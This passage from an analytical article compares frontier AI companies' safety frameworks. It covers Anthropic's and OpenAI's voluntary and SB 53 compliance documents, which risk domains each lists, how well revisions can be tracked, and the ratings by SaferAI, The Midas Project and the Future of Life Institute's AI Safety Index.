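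Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project's publication, called the compliance framework significantly thinner than the voluntary policy because it defines tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The law therefore made only the vague document enforceable, not Anthropic's detailed promises. She also argued that outside audits wouldn't fix this, because an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed a compliance framework it had designed to be easy to pass.

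One argument for keeping two documents is that a company's lawyers will cut ambitious promises if every one can lead to a penalty. A separate voluntary policy gives the company somewhere to make them. xAI's experience supports this argument. It used a single framework as both its voluntary policy and its compliance document, so its numerical limits became enforceable in January 2026, and it removed them six months later.

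A single document probably would also not have saved Anthropic's best-known promise, the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to hold back dangerous models. Even if that policy had been its SB 53 framework, Anthropic could have dropped the commitment in February 2026 by publishing the new text and a justification, which it did anyway. The law would have made more difference to the removals that Anthropic didn't explain, because Anthropic would have had to justify dropping the cyberattack and nuclear weapons domains if that counted as a material modification.

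When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that commitments like these "can't be abandoned quietly later". That is true only of commitments in the compliance framework. Nine and a half weeks after the announcement, Anthropic rewrote its other framework, which the law does not cover.

Anthropic didn't explain why that rewrite dropped cyberattack and nuclear and radiological weapons. It may have thought they were covered, since all three were already in the compliance framework. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a third list, this time of catastrophic risks that developers would have to test for under a law it proposed. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the list includes AI that automates its own research.

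| Risk domain | Compliance framework, as announced (December 2025) | Voluntary policy (since February 2026) | Proposed law (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Chemical weapons | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Cyberattack | Listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Loss of control or sabotage | Listed | Listed | Listed |
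| Automated AI research | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

None of the three lists includes manipulation. SB 53 doesn't require companies to cover it, but the EU's Code requires its signatories to. Anthropic's voluntary policy has its most elaborate threshold for automated AI research, but that danger is missing from the list in the company's announcement of the document that binds it in California.

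California may still be able to push companies towards fuller compliance documents. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check. As the state implements the law, it decides, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. That decision largely determines what public bodies can achieve by checking, because a vague framework leaves them little to verify.

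### Comparing versions across two documents

When each company had one framework, a reviewer could compare the new version with the old and list what the company had removed. That no longer works for OpenAI or Anthropic, because each now also has a legal compliance document. A reviewer who read only the Preparedness Framework would wrongly conclude that OpenAI has no policy on manipulation, and one who read only Anthropic's voluntary policy would wrongly conclude that Anthropic has none on cyberattack. But if the compliance document has only a heading for a domain, it would also be wrong to conclude that the company covers that domain and nothing was lost.

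The return of manipulation at OpenAI is hard to classify for the same reason. The company announced it in the sense that its 28 May post lists harmful manipulation among the areas the new framework covers. But the post omits that OpenAI had removed persuasion from its other framework a year earlier and had not restored it. The new document was a first edition, so there was no earlier version to compare it with and there were no changes to log.

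Changes in later editions should be easier to track. OpenAI promises to publish material updates, and its reasons for them, in a change log within 30 days. Because the promise is in its SB 53 framework, leaving a material change out of the log could break the law, whereas OpenAI faced no penalty for doing so in April 2025. However, OpenAI's legal staff decide which updates the framework needs, and the company is the first to judge which ones are material.

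Matching domains by name has also become less reliable. Microsoft and OpenAI both list loss of control, but OpenAI includes automated AI research under it, while Microsoft puts AI research under advanced autonomy. A chart that gave each company a tick for loss of control would hide this difference. METR's sample framework shows how a developer could make comparisons easier. In November 2025 METR published the new draft beside the previous one, with a key that marks which passages come from the EU's Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither, so readers can see what a developer would be free to delete if one of the laws changed.

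Companies now also record changes in more places. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on changes to the company's voluntary policy since the previous report, which helps anyone who missed a smaller update. It covers the thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, the rules on redaction, and the review of the reports themselves. The compliance framework was harder to work with because, when it first appeared, readers could not easily download it or copy text from it, and one had to extract the PDF from the web page's network traffic.

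Automated trackers can misreport changes to these documents. On 7 September 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), a site that monitors companies' policy pages, recorded an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and reported that OpenAI had removed a reference to the Hugging Face incident. The reference was only a link to another article at the foot of the announcement page, which OpenAI had replaced with links to newer articles. The tracker rated the change as low in severity and quoted the text on either side, so a reader could find the mistake in a minute or so.

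The opposite error, missing a real change, is harder to catch. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI is rewriting, for details of who decides on a release. OpenAI could change those details without editing the Frontier Governance Framework, which California requires it to follow, and a comparison of that document's versions would miss the change.

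## What ratings across companies found

Several groups have scored many companies by a single method instead of following one company's revisions. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a forum post, criticized people for paying almost no attention to what frameworks said or whether companies followed them, and for talking as if a company either had a safety plan or didn't. Ratings make finer distinctions. The three main ones all rank Anthropic first and give no company a good grade. But they don't reflect revisions well, and Anthropic's score in one hardly changed over the year in which it gave up its promise to pause.

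### The Seoul Tracker

The Midas Project published its Seoul Commitment Tracker in February 2025, when the frameworks promised in Seoul were due. The group checked whether each of the sixteen original signatories had publicly fulfilled every component of the promise and graded the results. Ten companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, fell short on at least one component, according to the group's press release in Journal of Cyber Policy. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-.

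The other six companies had fulfilled every component, but none of them got an A. The Midas Project attributed this to vague and incomplete thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. A company could evidently keep its Seoul promise with thresholds that the group considered inadequate.

The tracker's creator told forum readers not to take the grades too seriously, since they were one opinionated take on the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. The creator had hoped that companies would compete to have the best framework, or at least try out ideas that regulators could later adopt, but found that the frameworks differed mostly in how vague they were.

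### SaferAI's percentages

*Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) reported the first ratings by SaferAI, the nonprofit that later criticised Anthropic's rewritten policy. Of the six companies, Anthropic scored highest with 2.2 out of 5, which SaferAI called "moderate", and xAI scored lowest with zero.

SaferAI has since developed a much more detailed method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, what safeguards it promises, and who in the company is responsible. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the criterion to the highest possible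 standard, and wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework.

These scores are very low partly because SaferAI chose a demanding standard that older industries took decades to reach. A more useful comparison is with what AI companies have already promised. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best-scoring provision on every criterion from its peers. It would score 75% in governance, compared with a median of 20%, so most companies could improve a lot just by adopting provisions their peers already have. It would score only 28% on deciding what risk is acceptable, because no company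 has set measurable limits on the harm it will accept.

### How little a revision moves a score

SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 after the company rewrote its policy in October 2024. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI objected that Anthropic had replaced a numerical threshold with a description of what a model could do. In July 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, which would be 1.75 out of 5.

The rewrite explains only part of the drop, because SaferAI had also changed what it scored. Its first ratings covered all of a company's public documents, including research papers and system cards, and the later ones covered only the framework. This change probably also helps explain why Meta overtook Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as much as Meta in the first round. Google DeepMind said in a statement quoted by Semafor that the ratings didn't take all of its safety efforts into account.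 That is accurate, but SaferAI narrowed its ratings to frameworks because they describe what a company promises to keep doing, whereas a research paper describes what it did once.

The next two rounds are easier to compare because only two of the five companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks between rounds.

| Company | July 2025 | Stelling and colleagues | Revised in between |
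|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | No |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | No |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | Yes |

xAI had weakened its draft in many places, and it lost two points. Anthropic and Meta each lost a point without changing a word. Google's total didn't move at all, although Stelling and colleagues marked version 3.0 down on several criteria. For example, Google had named three internal councils that oversaw the framework and now referred only to an "appropriate governance function". It had also listed what it would monitor after a release, such as attempted misuse, and cut the list.

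This is mostly a matter of arithmetic. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, a company that dropped from full marks to zero on one would lose about 1.5 percentage points. A company could therefore delete its most important promise and lose fewer points than it might gain by describing its committees better. The scores for individual criteria are much more informative than the total, and Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning, with quotations, for all 780.

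### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. One area is safety frameworks, and others include test results, harm that products have already done, and protection for whistleblowers. The institute also sent each company a survey, which five answered.

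Seven outside experts then graded the companies: the academics Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sharon Li, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and could weight the indicators within an area as they liked. The institute averaged the grades for each area and then averaged the areas.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks only |
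|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences. A C+ is worth 2.3, which OpenAI missed by 0.02, and one passage of the index lists the company with a C+.

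The overall scores also don't reflect some changes that the graders thought important. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.64. A year later its score was 0.02 higher, although the company had dropped its promise to pause and the panel had criticised it for this. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use in between.

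### Did four companies retreat from pausing?

The index's most quoted finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. In the summary, the institute wrote that reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* attributed a version of this claim to the panel. But in the detailed findings, the quoted phrase comes from one reviewer and refers only to Anthropic. The remarks about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also come from one reviewer. The other graders may well have agreed, but the index doesn't establish this.

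The charge is clearly right about Anthropic and mostly right about Google, which no longer says it would pause development. The case against OpenAI is weaker. The reviewer cited its clause on rivals, which does loosen the framework, but the framework still requires a halt at the Critical level. The index gives little detail on Meta beyond the statement that the company had backslid.

None of these four companies appears to have responded publicly to the finding, but Mistral did respond to its own failing grade. It told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose weights anyone can download, because the businesses that use them can add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. The concern about concentrated power is serious, but it doesn't explain why Mistral lacks the safety framework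 it promised in Seoul. A company that can't recall a model after release arguably has more reason to decide in advance what would be too dangerous to publish.

### Which risks most frameworks cover

METR surveyed the same twelve frameworks as Stelling and colleagues but gave no grades. It recorded which elements each framework contains and which risk domains it names, as of December 2025. Its list of domains gives these totals:

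| Risk domain | Frameworks (of 12) | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 11 | All but Cohere |
| Cyberattack | 10 | All but Naver and Cohere, though Cohere lists malware |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | 6 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Automated AI research | 6 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Loss of control or misalignment | 3 | Google DeepMind, Naver, xAI |
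| Manipulation | 2 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
| Discrimination | 2 | Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Self-replication, as its own heading | 1 | Magic |

When OpenAI dropped persuasion, it joined the large majority of companies that don't cover it. Anthropic's removal of cyberattack in February 2026 was much more unusual, since almost every other company covers it. Companies have mostly converged on weapons and hacking, where it is easiest to describe how people would die or lose money. The low count for loss of control is a little misleading, because some companies cover part of that risk under automated AI research.

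The totals also include headings without thresholds, such as Anthropic's for cyber operations.

METR's count of other elements has the same limitation, because it shows whether a framework includes a commitment but not how strong the commitment is or whether it has weakened. All twelve frameworks include some form of accountability, but SaferAI's median score for governance was 20%, and only Anthropic clearly documented an executive responsible for managing these risks. METR also found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight, with Google in both groups. Seven months later, a reviewer for the index wrote that Google had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments. Both descriptions are defensible, because Google still wouldn't release a model past a threshold without an approved safety case.

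### Text or conduct?

SaferAI scores only the text of the frameworks. It acknowledges that a company could get good marks for a threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model, for promising audits by people who aren't independent, or for making promises it then breaks. xAI got 75% for committing to publish information about its risks, tying with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft for the top score. Elsewhere in the paper, Stelling and colleagues use xAI as their example of a company that didn't keep its commitments, because it released Grok 4 without the results it had promised to share.

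The index covers much more of what companies do. xAI got a D for its framework but an F for current harms, where reviewers cited reports of people using Grok to make sexual images of minors. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published framework, finished above xAI overall. That seems reasonable for a general safety rating, but it makes the overall grade a poor measure of the quality of a company's promises.

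Even the index mostly measures what companies disclose. The institute acknowledged that it can't verify their claims and has to assume official reports are true. It also can't assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely publish this. A careful but secretive company would therefore score badly, and one that misleads people well might score higher than it should.

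Two of the 37 indicators measure a company's relationship with the institute: whether it answered the survey, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that the institute recruited signatories for the statement. These two indicators have little effect on the total, but a company could fairly object to losing marks for declining to join a campaign.

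### Do the graders agree?

SaferAI and the index both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but the ratings differ on Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead, while AI Lab Watch gave Google 20% and Meta 5%, and the index also put Google well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explained that they scored only frameworks, and that Meta's contains more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring after release. The other two ratings gave credit for things like safety research, of which Google publishes a great deal. On frameworks alone, the index gives Google a C and Meta a C-, so most of the disagreement seems to be about what to count.

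The ratings aren't independent, so their agreement means less than it seems to. The institute used SaferAI's indicators for its grades on frameworks and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied. It used AI Lab Watch's records for its grades on safety research. The panel did its own grading, but it might easily have missed any clause that SaferAI missed.

Outsiders also can't check how far the seven experts agreed with one another, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. This matters more than usual because, as Axios noted, several panelists are prominent for their worries about advanced AI. Revanur's group, Encode, had also clashed publicly with OpenAI before the grading. The institute said it chose panelists without conflicts of interest, and Revanur may have graded OpenAI fairly. But OpenAI missed a C+ by so little that a single harsh grade could have made the difference.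 Publishing the grades, even without names, would show whether one outlier had moved the average.

SaferAI handled disagreement differently, with one researcher scoring each criterion first and two others reviewing the scores until few disagreements remained. This produces consistent scores but doesn't show how often three people working separately would have agreed. The published reasoning partly makes up for that, since readers who disagree with a score can see why SaferAI gave it.

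### Do ratings discourage specific promises?

The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create reputational pressure on companies to meet higher standards. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and pointed out that more than half of them now answer it. Meta, the only American company not to answer in late 2025, answered in 2026, but xAI stopped answering that year.

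Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch worried that this kind of pressure could backfire. When a forum user proposed a "wall of shame" for companies that retreat from their commitments, he replied that it would discourage companies from making commitments that anyone could check. He argued that a company that makes several real promises and breaks some is usually better than one that never promises anything, but only the first would end up on the wall. The user then suggested a colour-coded table in which a broken promise would still look better than no promise. Stein-Perlman thought this was progress, but he considered nearly all commitments so weak and vague that a rating should concentrate on other things. He was less worried about companies breaking their policies than about companies complying with vague ones and still being unsafe.

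The design of a rating affects how strong this incentive is. SaferAI's method rewards a precise promise when a company makes it and deducts nothing if the company breaks it, so it shouldn't discourage precision. But Stelling and colleagues scored only companies that had published a framework. At least six signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Inflection AI, had not, so they received no score, while Cohere published one and came last. The index avoids this problem by giving low grades to companies without frameworks.

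xAI is the best test of Stein-Perlman's worry, since it had two numerical limits and drew a damaging headline for exceeding one of them. The index's panel wanted thresholds that outsiders could measure, but it gave xAI little credit for these, calling them "effectively non-binding" because nobody at the company had clear authority to act on them. On frameworks, xAI got a D, compared with a D- for two companies that had published no framework at all. Less than four weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, xAI removed both limits.
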